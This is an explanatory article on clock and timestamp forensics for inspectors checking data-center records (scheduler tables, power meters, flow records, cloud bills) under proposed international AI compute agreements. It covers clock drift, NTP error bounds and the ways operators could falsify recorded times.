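# Clock and timestamp forensics across data-center record systems

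## What the inspector checks and how computer clocks go wrong

Clock and timestamp forensics is the study of recorded times as evidence, to determine when an event took place, how wrong the clock that stamped it was, and whether somebody later altered the record. Police examiners and security teams mostly apply it to personal computers, phones and company servers. A data center provides more evidence because several systems record the same work, each using its own clock. The job scheduler, which assigns machines to waiting work, writes a table with the start and end of every job. Power meters record the electricity each job draws, network devices log its traffic, and if a customer rents the machines, a cloud bill lists the hours.

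An inspector who receives all of these records has to decide whether their times can all be true together. A job that began at 02:00 should have raised the site's power draw at about 02:00, and the bill should start at about the same hour. Even clocks that nobody has tampered with are slightly wrong, so genuine records of one event seldom agree exactly. To interpret a disagreement, the inspector needs to know how much of it ordinary clock error can produce.

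### Why AI agreements need such checks

Proposals for verifying international limits on AI usually begin with self-reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large computing clusters declare what they own and what they run on it. Verifiers then check that the declarations are correct and complete. A cheating party could run undeclared work in a known data center or keep a data center hidden. Comparing records helps only with known sites, because a hidden one supplies no records to compare.

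*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for known sites. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the registry, and the data center then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so errors in recorded times directly change the total. If a job on 4,000 chips stopped at 13:00 but the registry records 14:00, the registry wrongly attributes 4,000 chip-hours to that job, which could hide other work.

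*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that satellites and intelligence work do not give one state reliable, detailed knowledge of another's computing, and that verification therefore needs the cooperation of the party being examined. That party has an interest in the result, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) adopts the working rule that the operator (the party that runs the hardware) declares its work and the verifier gives the declaration no credit until outside measurement supports it.

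Limits on AI research raise the same need. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with such limits. One requires high-risk organizations to keep an auditable record of important activities, including computing workloads, and to give inspectors selected parts on request. Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention already declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors. Scher considers recordkeeping easier to introduce than stationing auditors inside a company, but weaker as evidence. Records could still become more important once AI systems can do the research well themselves. Human researchers have colleagues who can talk about the work, but Scher expects most research by AI systems to need only computing as an input. Computing records would then make up a larger share of whatever evidence exists.

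None of these records is enough by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both cloud billing records and power monitoring as ways to verify compliance, but notes that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, also found that power measurements alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. An inspector can learn more by comparing the records, which requires a common timeline.

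### The example site

The worked examples all use one invented data center. It has 10,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work). Each draws 1.2 kilowatts at full load, including its share of cooling and other overhead, so the site draws 12 megawatts. Five systems record what happens there.

| Record | What it holds | Time step |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's job table | Start, end and number of accelerators for each job | 1 second |
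| Rack power readings | Power draw of each rack | One reading every 30 seconds |
| Utility meter | Energy delivered to the whole site | One total every 15 minutes |
| Network flow records | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | Each record closes after 60 seconds |
| Cloud bill | Accelerator-hours charged to the customer | 1 hour |

The operator declares one job, which used 4,000 accelerators from 02:00 to 14:00 UTC. At 1.2 kilowatts each, the accelerators account for 4.8 megawatts. Over twelve hours, the job comes to 48,000 accelerator-hours and 57.6 megawatt-hours.

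From those figures, the inspector can work out what the other records should show. Each of 48 consecutive totals from the utility meter should include 1.2 megawatt-hours for this job. The bill should have twelve hourly lines of 4,000 accelerator-hours, and every rack meter involved should have 1,440 readings consistent with a working rack. The inspector can check these amounts with arithmetic, but needs some knowledge of the clocks to check that they fall at the right times.

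### How clocks measure time, and how they fail

True time here means Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference scale. UTC runs at the rate of atomic time. Since 1972 timekeepers have also kept it close to the time given by the Earth's rotation by adding a "leap second" when the gap reached 0.9 seconds, which they have done 27 times. Luo (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted on 15 October 2026 to let UTC run without leap seconds from 20 May 2027. The permitted gap will rise to 3,600 seconds. An earlier decision, BIPM's *Resolution 4*, had allowed until 2035 for the change. A machine that mishandles a leap second can run a second off until something corrects it, but the inspector will no longer be able to accept that as an innocent explanation for errors in records made after the change.

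A clock offset is how far a clock is from UTC at a given moment. The examples count it as clock time minus true time, so a clock with an offset of +3 seconds is three seconds fast. Clock drift is the rate at which an uncorrected clock gains or loses time, and engineers express it in parts per million (ppm). A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

- 1 ppm is 0.0864 seconds a day;
- 20 ppm is 1.728 seconds a day.

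If a clock drifts at a steady rate, its offset equals the starting offset plus the drift rate multiplied by the elapsed time. A clock that starts out correct and drifts at 20 ppm is one second wrong after 50,000 seconds (just under fourteen hours) and almost 52 seconds wrong after thirty days. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions separate twice as fast, by 3.456 seconds a day.

*Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) uses 20 ppm as a conservative drift rate. At that rate, two clocks checked every 20 milliseconds drift apart by at most 0.8 microseconds between checks, so drift hardly matters on machines that synchronize often. The offset is harder to eliminate, because checking more often does not remove the uncertainty in measuring it.

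*SoK: Timeline Based Event Reconstruction for Digital Forensics* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) attributes drift to temperature changes, voltage fluctuations and flaws in the clock circuit. Because temperature and voltage vary, drift varies too, and the straight-line formula is an approximation. The paper also lists larger errors. A time server can send the wrong time, and a mistake over time zones or daylight saving shifts a local time by hours, while drift shifts it by seconds. The size of an error is therefore a first clue to its cause. A discrepancy of exactly one hour suggests a wrong time zone or daylight saving setting, while one that grows by a second or two every day suggests an uncorrected clock.

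Being online doesn't guarantee that a computer has the right time. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, which found only about 74% of them within ten seconds of a reference clock. That result is old and comes from a mixed population of machines, and a modern AI data center ought to do far better.

Most data centers correct their clocks against an outside source. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) sets a computer's clock by exchanging messages with time servers over an ordinary network, and is typically meant to keep the error to a few milliseconds. Under the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), a device measures its offset from a master clock and corrects its own clock by that amount, as *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025) describes. A receiver for GPS or a similar system supplies the time from the satellites'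 atomic clocks. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), which presents a collection of robot sensor data, describes synchronizing a computer's clock to such a receiver.

Computers also keep two different kinds of time. Wall-clock time is the date and time of day, and an administrator or a synchronization program can move it in either direction. Since-boot time, which programmers call monotonic time, counts the seconds since the machine last started. It never runs backwards, and resetting the wall clock does not make it jump. Suppose a log holds both, and two neighbouring entries read as follows:

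| Since-boot time | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|
| 50,000 seconds | 02:00:00 |
| 50,010 seconds | 01:00:10 |

Somebody or something set the wall clock back by an hour during the ten seconds between the entries. The since-boot count is useful evidence because it reveals such changes, but it resets to zero at every restart, and a person who controls the operating system can falsify it too.

Even a perfect clock can leave an imprecise record. Granularity is the smallest step a timestamp can show, or the length of the interval that a meter or bill adds up. If the scheduler drops fractions of a second, its entry "02:00:00" covers every moment up to 02:00:01. Recording delay is the time between an event and when a system stamps or writes its record. A network flow record that closes at 02:01:00 may include a packet from 57 seconds earlier, at 02:00:03. Heinzl and Nissl also distinguish the time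 of an event from the time a system observed it, and add that a late record can still carry the correct event time.

The error bound is the largest amount by which a timestamp can differ from the true time of its event, given what the inspector knows about the clock and the record. Suppose a scheduler's clock stays within 0.1 seconds of UTC, and the scheduler drops fractions of a second and stamps a job's start up to two seconds late. Dropping the fraction can make the timestamp up to one second early, and the delay can make it up to two seconds late. Adding the clock error to each, the timestamp can be at most 1.1 seconds early or 2.1 seconds late, so the error bound is 2.1 seconds. When two timestamps come from different systems, the inspector can tell from them which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. Heinzl and Nissl give this rule for clock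 error and rounding, and it also holds when the bounds include delay.

### Four ways to falsify a time

Forensic writers, including Breitinger and colleagues, commonly distinguish interfering at the time of an event, such as by changing the clock, from altering the records afterwards. For a data center, it helps to divide the possibilities further, into four.

In a live clock change, someone sets a machine's clock wrong while it is running, so that its records are created with false times. If the operator sets the scheduler's clock two hours slow and starts the example job at 04:00 UTC, the job table will show a start time of 02:00. The machine's log lines and file dates will match. A search for edited records will find nothing, because nobody edited them. The operator may not need to touch the scheduler's machine, since interfering with the NTP service that supplies its time can have the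 same effect.

A shifted entry describes a real event whose recorded time someone has moved earlier or later. Say the example job started at 03:00, and the operator later changed the start in the table to 02:00. The job is genuine and its results exist, but the table now shows it running on 4,000 accelerators between 02:00 and 03:00, when they could have been doing something else.

A backdated entry is a record written later than the time it bears. An operator who learns on 20 March that the inspector has questions about the power draw on 3 March can add a job to the table with times on 3 March, even if the job never ran. Systems with no tampering also write records slightly after the event because of recording delay, so it is reasonable to suspect backdating only if the gap is longer than the system's normal operation could explain.

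A common shift moves every record under the operator's control by the same amount. If the job table, the rack readings and the flow records all move by forty minutes, comparisons among them give the same results as before. To detect the shift, the inspector needs a record the operator doesn't control, such as the electricity company's own copy of the meter data.

Most of these can also have innocent causes. If all the machines share a wrong time-zone setting, their timestamps shift by the same number of whole hours, and a slow import of old data can resemble backdating. A timestamp test can show that a time is false well before anyone can explain why. Breitinger and colleagues caution that even after finding a clock that looks manipulated, an examiner will still have difficulty telling tampering from accidental misconfiguration.

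### Why agreement is not proof

Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged sequence of event times can be consistent with itself, so checking consistency does not establish authenticity. At the example site, someone who wants to invent a job on 4,000 accelerators can assume 1.2 kilowatts each, write power readings that add up to 4.8 megawatts, and produce flow records for the same twelve hours, adding some noise if they are careful.

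Breitinger and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which manipulated timestamps were very likely to be detected, especially in file metadata (the dates that a computer stores with each file), partly because it is hard to forge a timestamp without causing inconsistencies elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because the difficulty depends on the attacker. A person who alters file dates on one computer also has to alter every other place where that computer recorded the time, and usually forgets some. A data-center operator may administer every machine involved, can change records by script, and may have weeks to prepare. Heinzl and Nissl classify attackers by what they control, which ranges from file dates to single records, one machine, or all the sensors. They conclude that records alone cannot establish that an unobserved event took place if the attacker controls all the sensors.

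If two records contradict each other by more than their error bounds allow, at least one record is wrong or the inspector has misjudged a bound. Agreement between records doesn't show that the site is honest, because a competent forger could also make them agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier check both that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are consistent. It proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so that an inspector can later match the traffic against the declared work. Comparing the operator's own timestamps only tests whether its claims are consistent.

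The strength of agreement between records as evidence depends on who could have changed them. At the example site, the operator administers the machines that hold the job table, the rack readings and the flow records. The electricity company owns the utility meter, so a match with its readings counts for more. So does a match with the customer's own copy of the cloud bill, unless the customer is colluding with the operator. But these are the two coarsest of the five records, with time steps of fifteen minutes and an hour.

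## What the timestamp in each record means

The time step is only one of the things an inspector needs to know about a timestamp. The first working step is therefore an inventory. For each source, the inspector writes down:

- which clock supplies the time;
- which moment of the event the time marks;
- the granularity and the recording delay;
- the time zone;
- who could alter the record.

A mistake in the inventory, such as reading local time as UTC, can make an honest site's records look shifted.

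### Job schedulers

Many large computing sites use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains. Slurm's central controller sets the job times, so the start time of a job on 4,000 accelerators comes from a single clock. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that prints Slurm's job records, defines four times for each job.

| Field | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Submit | The user handed in the job |
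| Eligible | The job became eligible to run |
| Start | The job began |
| End | The job terminated |

Start and End are the two timestamps that matter for counting accelerator-hours. The time between them can overstate a job's use, because an administrator can suspend the job and release its processors to other jobs. Slurm records the suspended time in a separate field, which the inspector should ask for.

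The way the operator runs the command also affects the printout. If a job goes back into the queue and runs again, Slurm resets its submit time and by default prints only the latest record, so the list omits earlier runs, even if they used accelerator-hours. One option also replaces start and end times outside the requested period with the limits of that period. In an example from SchedMD, a job that started at 11:33:16 appears with a start of 11:40:00 because the request began at 11:40. An inspector who sees several jobs starting at the same round time should check for this option before suspecting anything else.

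Slurm prints whole seconds and, by default, no time zone. According to a SchedMD support exchange, *Ticket 4829* (2018), Slurm stores each time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC and converts it to local time for display. In central Europe, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 occurs twice on the night when the clocks go back, so a printed start of 02:30 that night could mean either of two times an hour apart. For a job on 4,000 accelerators, that difference amounts to 4,000 accelerator-hours. Operators can avoid this ambiguity by setting Slurm to print the stored number of seconds.

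Some changes that the operator's administrators make to the database are routine. For example, Slurm's administration tool has a command to repair "runaway" jobs, which the cluster has lost track of and which have no proper end time. SchedMD explains that the repair sets the job's end time to the latest of its submit, eligible and start times and marks the job as completed. If the job did run, the latest of these is normally the start time, so the table will show a duration of zero. If this happened to the example job, its 48,000 accelerator-hours would disappear from the job table, although the power and network records would still contain signs of the work. According to a copy of the manual at RPTU, a German university, the repair requires at least Slurm's "Operator" access level, so the inspector can ask who had that access and when they used the command.

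### From the logged start to the first real load

A scheduler's start time is when the job received its machines, but the accelerators may not work hard until some minutes later. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of AI jobs on Nvidia H100 accelerators ten times a second. When they fine-tuned the large language model Llama-2 70B, there was a ramp-up of about three minutes before the regular training pattern began. During that time the software loaded the saved model and the data, prepared the accelerators, and divided the model's working data among them.

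The ramp-up took about three minutes whether the job used two servers or sixteen. But the largest of these runs used only 64 accelerators, and a job on 4,000 could take longer to load. An inspector should measure the ramp-up time on several undisputed jobs at the site and use three minutes only as a starting figure. For a three-minute ramp-up on 4,000 accelerators, the job table includes the full 200 accelerator-hours, although the power records show much less than full load.

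The end of a job can have a similar gap. Slurm's "completed" state means all processes on all the servers have terminated. If one server is still writing results to disk, the accelerators in the other servers may already be idle while the table still lists the job as running.

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes a university cluster where the scheduler, Slurm, runs one script before each job to start data collection and another afterwards to stop it. The processor data are readings taken every ten seconds, with a time field that counts up from zero at the start of collection. To find the date and time of a reading, an analyst has to add the start time from the job table. If a forger changes that start time, the whole series shifts with it, without any edit to the series. Its agreement with the job table is therefore no evidence that the job started when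 the table shows.

The Supercloud also keeps these readings on the server's own disk and copies them to central storage only after the job ends. The central copy of the first reading from a twelve-hour job may therefore have been created twelve hours after the reading was taken. An inspector who did not know about the copying could mistake an ordinary file for a backdated one.

Other sites collect accelerator data independently of the scheduler. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a year of data from Polaris, a 560-server supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The scheduler's machine recorded the job times, and a separate monitoring system took accelerator readings every five seconds. Each reading had a time and a server name but no job number, so the analysts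 had to use the times to match readings to jobs. A clock offset can therefore assign readings to the wrong job. If the two clocks differ by ten seconds, two readings from every server will be on the wrong side of each boundary between jobs.

### Sensors on the chip

A reading from an accelerator's built-in power sensor passes through several steps before it reaches a log. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: the sensor takes a measurement, the driver (the software that operates the chip) publishes it, and a monitoring program reads the published value. Each step runs on its own schedule. If the program reads twice before the driver publishes a new value, it gets the same value both times and may log it with two different timestamps. The inspector should find out whether the time in a log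 is when the sensor took the measurement or when the program read it.

Averaging adds to the lag. McDaniel and colleagues ran a program that switched AMD accelerators between idle and full load every second, and compared the reported power with the known pattern. On the MI250X, the reported average took a few seconds to show the full step from idle to maximum. On the newer MI300A, it took about half a second. Both chips also have a counter of total energy used, which updates every millisecond. Dividing the increase between two counter readings by the time between them gives a power figure that follows the load within a few milliseconds. The counter is therefore better evidence of when a load began than the power figure that most tools display.

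Nvidia's sensors have a comparable lag. Yang, Adámek and Armour tested more than 70 Nvidia chips, from old models up to the H100, in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). On the H100, the default power reading is an average over the past second, so after a sudden rise in load it climbs in a straight line and takes a full second to reach the new level. An "instant" option responds faster but covers only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so it can miss short bursts.

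The same field can also change meaning when the operator updates the software. On several Nvidia models, Yang and colleagues found that the default reading covered one second under older drivers, 100 milliseconds under driver version 530, and one second again under later versions. The inventory should therefore include the driver version and the date of each update.

McDaniel and colleagues give a formula for the part of a work phase in which averaged readings are reliable. If the phase runs from *t*<sub>s</sub> to *t*<sub>e</sub>, the reliable window is

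*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>r</sub> to *t*<sub>e</sub> − *t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*<sub>f</sub>

where *t*<sub>d</sub> is the delay before the reading begins to move, *t*<sub>r</sub> is the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the step, and *t*<sub>f</sub> is the time it takes to fall back. A one-second average rises and falls in 0.8 seconds by this measure. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a ten-second burst of work would have 8.2 seconds of reliable readings, and a one-second burst would have none. For a job that lasts twelve hours the loss is trivial, but it limits how closely the readings can date the job's beginning and end.

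### Server controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors temperatures, fans and power. Other machines usually query it through a protocol called IPMI. The power readings obtained this way have no timestamp, as *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) notes, and the controller supplies them only at intervals on the order of seconds. The time in the log therefore comes from the program that requested the reading. The reading may also be older than that time suggests, because some server firmware averages power over three to five seconds, according to *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues, 2024).

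The controller does have a clock, which it uses for its log of hardware events such as power failures and restarts. openUBMC's *Get SEL Time* (2025), the documentation for an open-source controller, defines the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in local time, whereas Slurm counts in UTC. At a site two hours ahead of UTC, the two numbers for the same moment will differ by 7,200. Values up to 536,870,912 (dates up to 5 January 1987) instead count the seconds since the controller's log started up, and apply to events from before anyone set the clock. An entry dated two minutes past midnight on 1 January 1970 is therefore a sign of a recent restart and no reason for suspicion.

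The server normally sets the controller's clock while booting. Debian's *ISELTIME(8)*, the manual for a tool that sets the clock from the running system, recommends running the tool periodically if a server doesn't reboot for many weeks. AI servers may well run that long, and at 20 ppm the controller's clock would drift by almost a minute in a month.

This isolation can help an inspector. On at least one server model, according to *Server Management Functional Specifications* (hosted on ManualsLib), a time change made in the operating system does not reach the controller until the next reboot. If the operator set that server's main clock back two hours, the controller's event log would stay on the old time until then. But an administrator who thought of it could also change the controller's clock, with a tool like the one in Debian.

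Confusion over time zones is common enough that some log-reading tools correct for it automatically. Jarrod Johnson, a developer quoted in a mailing-list post by Stuart B. (2018), described a tool that reads each controller's clock whenever it fetches the log, then shifts every entry by the difference between that clock and the actual time. This works well for a wrong time zone, which affects all entries equally. It gives wrong results if someone reset the clock between the logged event and the query, because the tool then applies the current offset to entries made under a different one. An inspector should ask for the log as the controller stored it and the correction the tool made.

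### Rack units and the utility meter

Rack power units measure the electricity going to each connected device. A collector program polls them over the network, commonly with SNMP, a protocol for querying equipment, and stamps the answers using its own clock. Because the query takes time, the timestamp may not match the moment of measurement. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) reports readings taken every second from servers but only every 30 seconds from rack units, because faster polling of the rack units was unreliable. The example site also polls its rack units every 30 seconds. The operator runs the collector and could therefore alter both the readings and their timestamps.

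The utility meter's 15-minute totals don't directly show when power changed within an interval. Some data files label each interval by its start and others by its end, so a reader who assumes the wrong convention will shift the whole series by exactly 15 minutes. For the example job, that would move 1,000 accelerator-hours across the job's start and another 1,000 across its end.

Utility data often stay on local standard time all year, while the site's other local records switch to daylight saving time, so the two differ by an hour for part of the year. Electricity companies also fill gaps in their data with estimates, which they normally flag. An estimated total is not evidence of when anything happened, so the inspector should leave it out of any timing test. The inspector should request the company's own copy of the data.

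### Measured alignment at the Orfeo data center

Pasianotto and colleagues also measured how regular such timestamps are. They recorded 28 days of normal operation at Orfeo, a research data center in Trieste with about 70 servers that synchronized their clocks with NTP. The servers were supposed to take readings on every full second, so the researchers calculated how far the timestamps in each type of record lay from the nearest full second.

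| Record | Median distance from the nearest second |
|---|---|
| Operating-system counters (processor, memory, disk, network) | 1 to 8 ms |
| Electricity meters for the facility | 25 ms |
| Server power, from the controllers | 130 ms |
| Other server sensors, from the controllers | 236 ms |
| Rack power | 353 ms |

The operating system can read its own counters almost immediately, but querying a controller or a rack unit takes longer. Pasianotto and colleagues attribute the larger figures to this delay, not clock error. They conclude that analysts can safely match records second by second and should allow a two-second window for the slower sources.

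That conclusion is reasonable for energy research, but an inspector should rely on it less. The method measures each timestamp's distance from the nearest second, which can never exceed 500 milliseconds, so it cannot reveal a longer delay. A rack reading that arrived 900 milliseconds late would count as only 100 milliseconds off. In one set of readings, of processor frequency and power, the median distance was 249 milliseconds, with a quarter of the values below 124 and a quarter above 374. Timestamps scattered at random would give almost exactly those figures, so the figures contain practically no information about the delay.

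The accelerator power readings had a distance of zero in every case, probably because the software rounded their times to whole seconds. The measurements don't show how close the clocks were to UTC, since the table would look the same if every clock at Orfeo had been exactly one minute slow. An inspector can use the Orfeo figures as a guide to the jitter that honest polling produces, but needs other evidence for the size of the clock offset.

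### Network devices

A flow record lists the two machines, the amount of data, and the times of the first and last packets. Routers and switches commonly export these records in Cisco's NetFlow format or in its standardized successor, IPFIX.

In NetFlow version 9, documented in RFC 3954, packet times are given in milliseconds since the device booted. Each batch of exported records has a header with two readings taken together, the time since boot and the UTC time in whole seconds. Software uses these readings to convert the packet times to UTC. For example, if the header has a UTC time of 02:01:00 and a time since boot of 864,000,000 milliseconds (ten days), a flow's first packet with a time of 863,943,000 milliseconds arrived 57 seconds before the export, at 02:00:03.

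Because the header drops fractions of a second, the calculated date can be up to one second early, even though the packet times are given in milliseconds. A wrong device clock causes larger errors. If someone sets the clock back an hour during a flow, the software will date the entire flow an hour early, including the packets from before the change. The since-boot counter is 32 bits long and returns to zero after about 49.7 days, and poorly written software can treat this as a restart.

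IPFIX (RFC 7011) lets the manufacturer choose whether a device exports absolute times, in seconds, milliseconds or finer units, or times since boot, as NetFlow does. The inspector should find out which form the device used and request the original values. Collectors often convert since-boot times to absolute times and discard the originals.

Devices close the record of a continuing flow after an "active timeout" and begin another, so that a transfer lasting hours doesn't go unrecorded until it ends. The timeout is 60 seconds at the example site, but 30 minutes is a common default. Each record gives the total amount of data but not how the traffic was spread over the period, so with a 30-minute timeout, a burst could have occurred at any point in the half hour.

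Many sites also poll the traffic counters on each network connection. The counters are running totals with no times attached, so the timestamp comes from the poller's clock. If the poller reads the counters every five minutes, the inspector can date an increase only to a five-minute period. A missed poll doubles that period, and a device restart can reset the counters to zero.

Network devices and servers send messages about events, such as a failed connection, in a format called syslog. The older form, which RFC 3164 describes, has neither a year nor a time zone. The newer standard, RFC 5424, allows a full date with a UTC offset and fractions of a second down to microseconds. It also has an optional field for clock quality, with three entries:

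- whether the sender has correct time-zone information;
- whether it synchronizes its clock to a reliable outside source;
- the maximum error of the clock, in microseconds.

When present, this field gives an inspector a stated error bound for each message, but the third entry is usually a figure that an administrator typed into the configuration, so it is the operator's claim and not a measurement. Many devices leave the field out. Syslog messages also pass through servers that may add their own time of receipt. A genuine message normally arrives within moments of its original timestamp, so a long gap between the two times needs an explanation, such as a network failure.

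### Cloud bills and activity logs

Cloud companies bill by period. Amazon's Cost and Usage Reports, for example, can list each type of use by the hour, with the hour's start and end times in UTC. A machine that ran from 02:20 to 03:00 appears on the line for 02:00 to 03:00 with two-thirds of an hour of use. A machine that ran from 02:00 to 02:40 would have the same entry, because the line shows how long the machine ran within the hour but not when.

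Bills also change after the event. Amazon updates its reports at least once a day until it finalizes the charges for the month, and it can add refunds or credits after that. So a line that appears several days after the hour it refers to may be normal. The inspector should keep every version of the bill and check whether a revision changed the hours of use or only the price.

The provider's activity log has much finer times. Amazon's version, CloudTrail, records requests such as an instruction to start a machine. The timestamp is the UTC time at which Amazon completed the request, according to the clock of the server that handled it. The entry typically reaches the customer within about five minutes. The timestamp dates the instruction closely but not the machine's work, because the machine still has to boot and load its software, and may then sit idle.

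If the operator rents its machines from an independent cloud company, that company holds its own copy of both records, and the operator can't edit that copy. At the example site, the operator is the cloud provider, so the only outside copy is the customer's.

### Error bounds at the example site

The bounds below for the five records assume that the operator's servers and network devices stay within 0.1 seconds of UTC, which the inspector has to confirm from their synchronization logs. They also assume that the utility meter's clock is within 10 seconds, that its data file labels each interval by its start, and that the rack units average power over five seconds, the upper figure Jagannadharao and colleagues give for server firmware. Another site would need its own values.

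Most of these errors go mainly in one direction. Averaging and polling make a rise in rack power appear late, never early, so the inspector should calculate the earliest and latest acceptable times separately when comparing records. From the earlier calculation, the scheduler's timestamp can be up to 1.1 seconds early or 2.1 seconds late. The first rack reading to show the full load can be between 0.1 seconds early and 36.1 seconds late, and the load itself may follow the start by up to three minutes. In honest records, that reading can therefore be stamped at most 2.2 seconds before the logged start and at most 217.2 seconds after it. Clock error and delay cannot explain idle racks reaching full load a minute *before* the job's logged start, but a delay of two minutes after it is unremarkable.

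| Record | Event that the inspector wants to date | Error bound | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's job table | The scheduler starts or ends the job | 2.1 seconds | Up to 2 seconds of recording delay, plus 0.1 seconds of clock error. |
| Rack power readings | The rack reaches full load | 36.1 seconds | Up to 5 seconds until the average shows the full step, 30 seconds until the next reading, 1 second for the query and 0.1 seconds of clock error. |
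| Utility meter | The site's power draw changes | 910 seconds | The change can come up to 900 seconds after the start of the interval, and the meter's clock can be 10 seconds wrong. |
| Network flow records | Any one packet in the record | 61.1 seconds | The packet can come up to 60 seconds after the first one. Whole seconds in the header add 1 second, and clock error adds 0.1. For the first and last packets alone, the bound is 1.1 seconds. |
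| Cloud bill | Charged use starts or stops | 3,600.1 seconds | The change can come at any point in the hour, and the billing system's clock can be 0.1 seconds wrong. |

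## Working out each clock's error from its synchronization logs

The error bounds for the example site assume that the operator's machines stay within 0.1 seconds of UTC. An inspector can check this, because the programs that correct a computer's clock can also log what they measure and change. With those logs, the inspector can estimate how wrong the scheduler's clock was at 02:00 on a day months ago, and how far off that estimate could be. But the operator keeps the logs, so the inspector needs to test them too.

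### How NTP measures a clock's error

A computer that uses NTP (the client) sends a request to a time server and receives a reply. The exchange produces four timestamps.

| Timestamp | Moment | Clock that stamps it |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The request leaves the client | Client |
| T2 | The request reaches the server | Server |
| T3 | The reply leaves the server | Server |
| T4 | The reply reaches the client | Client |

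Huppert, Moura and colleagues (2026), in *BigTime*, give the two formulas that the client applies:

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

NTP defines offset as server time minus client time, the reverse of the convention used so far. A positive offset therefore means the client's clock is behind the server's.

Suppose the scheduler's clock is 40 milliseconds slow and messages take 10 milliseconds in each direction. The scheduler sends a request when its own clock shows 02:00:00.000. The server's clock shows 02:00:00.050 when the request arrives and 02:00:00.051 when the reply leaves. The scheduler receives the reply at 02:00:00.021 by its own clock. The calculated offset is (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 milliseconds, which matches the scheduler's actual error, and the round-trip delay is 21 − 1 = 20 milliseconds.

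Suppose the reply takes 30 milliseconds because of heavy traffic. T4 becomes 02:00:00.041, so the calculated offset is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 milliseconds and the delay is 40 milliseconds. The clock is still 40 milliseconds slow, so the measurement is wrong by 10 milliseconds. The formula assumes that both directions take equally long. If they don't, the error is half the difference between the two delays, as Deshpande, Vogel and colleagues (2026) derive in *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion*. The client cannot correct for this because it knows only the total delay.

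The measured offset can be wrong by at most half the round-trip delay, because neither message can arrive before it leaves. In the second exchange, the true offset must be between 10 and 50 milliseconds.

*Monitoring Options*, a manual page for the NTP program ntpd, contains a sample log line in which, by the timestamps, the request took 42 milliseconds and the reply took 712. The formula gives an offset of −335 milliseconds, so the client's clock appears to be a third of a second fast. But the offset can be wrong by up to half the round-trip delay, which here is 377 milliseconds, so the clock may have been exactly right and the reply slow. An inspector who looked only at the offset would report an error that may not exist.

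If the measured offset between two clocks is larger than half the round-trip delay, unequal network delays cannot fully account for it, and at least one clock is wrong. Huppert and colleagues applied this test to seven large public time services, querying the servers every five minutes for a day from a machine in Sweden whose clock followed satellite and atomic references. Three of Microsoft's servers failed, with 199 replies outside the limit and errors of up to 50 milliseconds that lasted several hours. The test can miss an error almost as large as the full round-trip delay, because unequal delays can reduce the measured offset by up to half that delay. It therefore works best over short network paths.

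### From one exchange to an error bound

Most time servers get their own time from other servers, so errors can accumulate along the chain. NTP keeps two running totals. Root delay is the total round-trip delay back to the reference clock at the top of the chain. Root dispersion is an allowance for the other measurement errors along the way and for drift since the last measurement. Mills (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, defines the maximum error as

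root dispersion + root delay / 2

A daemon (a program that runs in the background) usually corrects a clock gradually, so part of the last measured offset may remain. *Cloudprofiler* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) adds this remaining offset to the error bound, which is otherwise the root dispersion plus half the root delay. With a root delay of 20 milliseconds, a root dispersion of 5 and a remaining offset of 2, the clock is wrong by at most 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 milliseconds.

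Between measurements, the dispersion typically grows at 15 ppm, according to Mills, or 54 milliseconds an hour. Starting from 17 milliseconds, the bound passes 0.1 seconds after about 92 minutes without a measurement and reaches 1.3 seconds after a day. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the daemon has already estimated the clock's drift rate and continues to correct for it.

Without that correction, computer clocks can drift much faster than the 20 ppm in the earlier examples. Among about 20,000 Internet hosts that used NTP, the median clock had a frequency error of 78 ppm, or almost seven seconds a day, and some exceeded 500 ppm. If a machine restarts without its saved correction and cannot reach a time server, the inspector should use the clock's uncorrected rate from the frequency column in earlier logs.

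### What PTP adds, and how accurate both are

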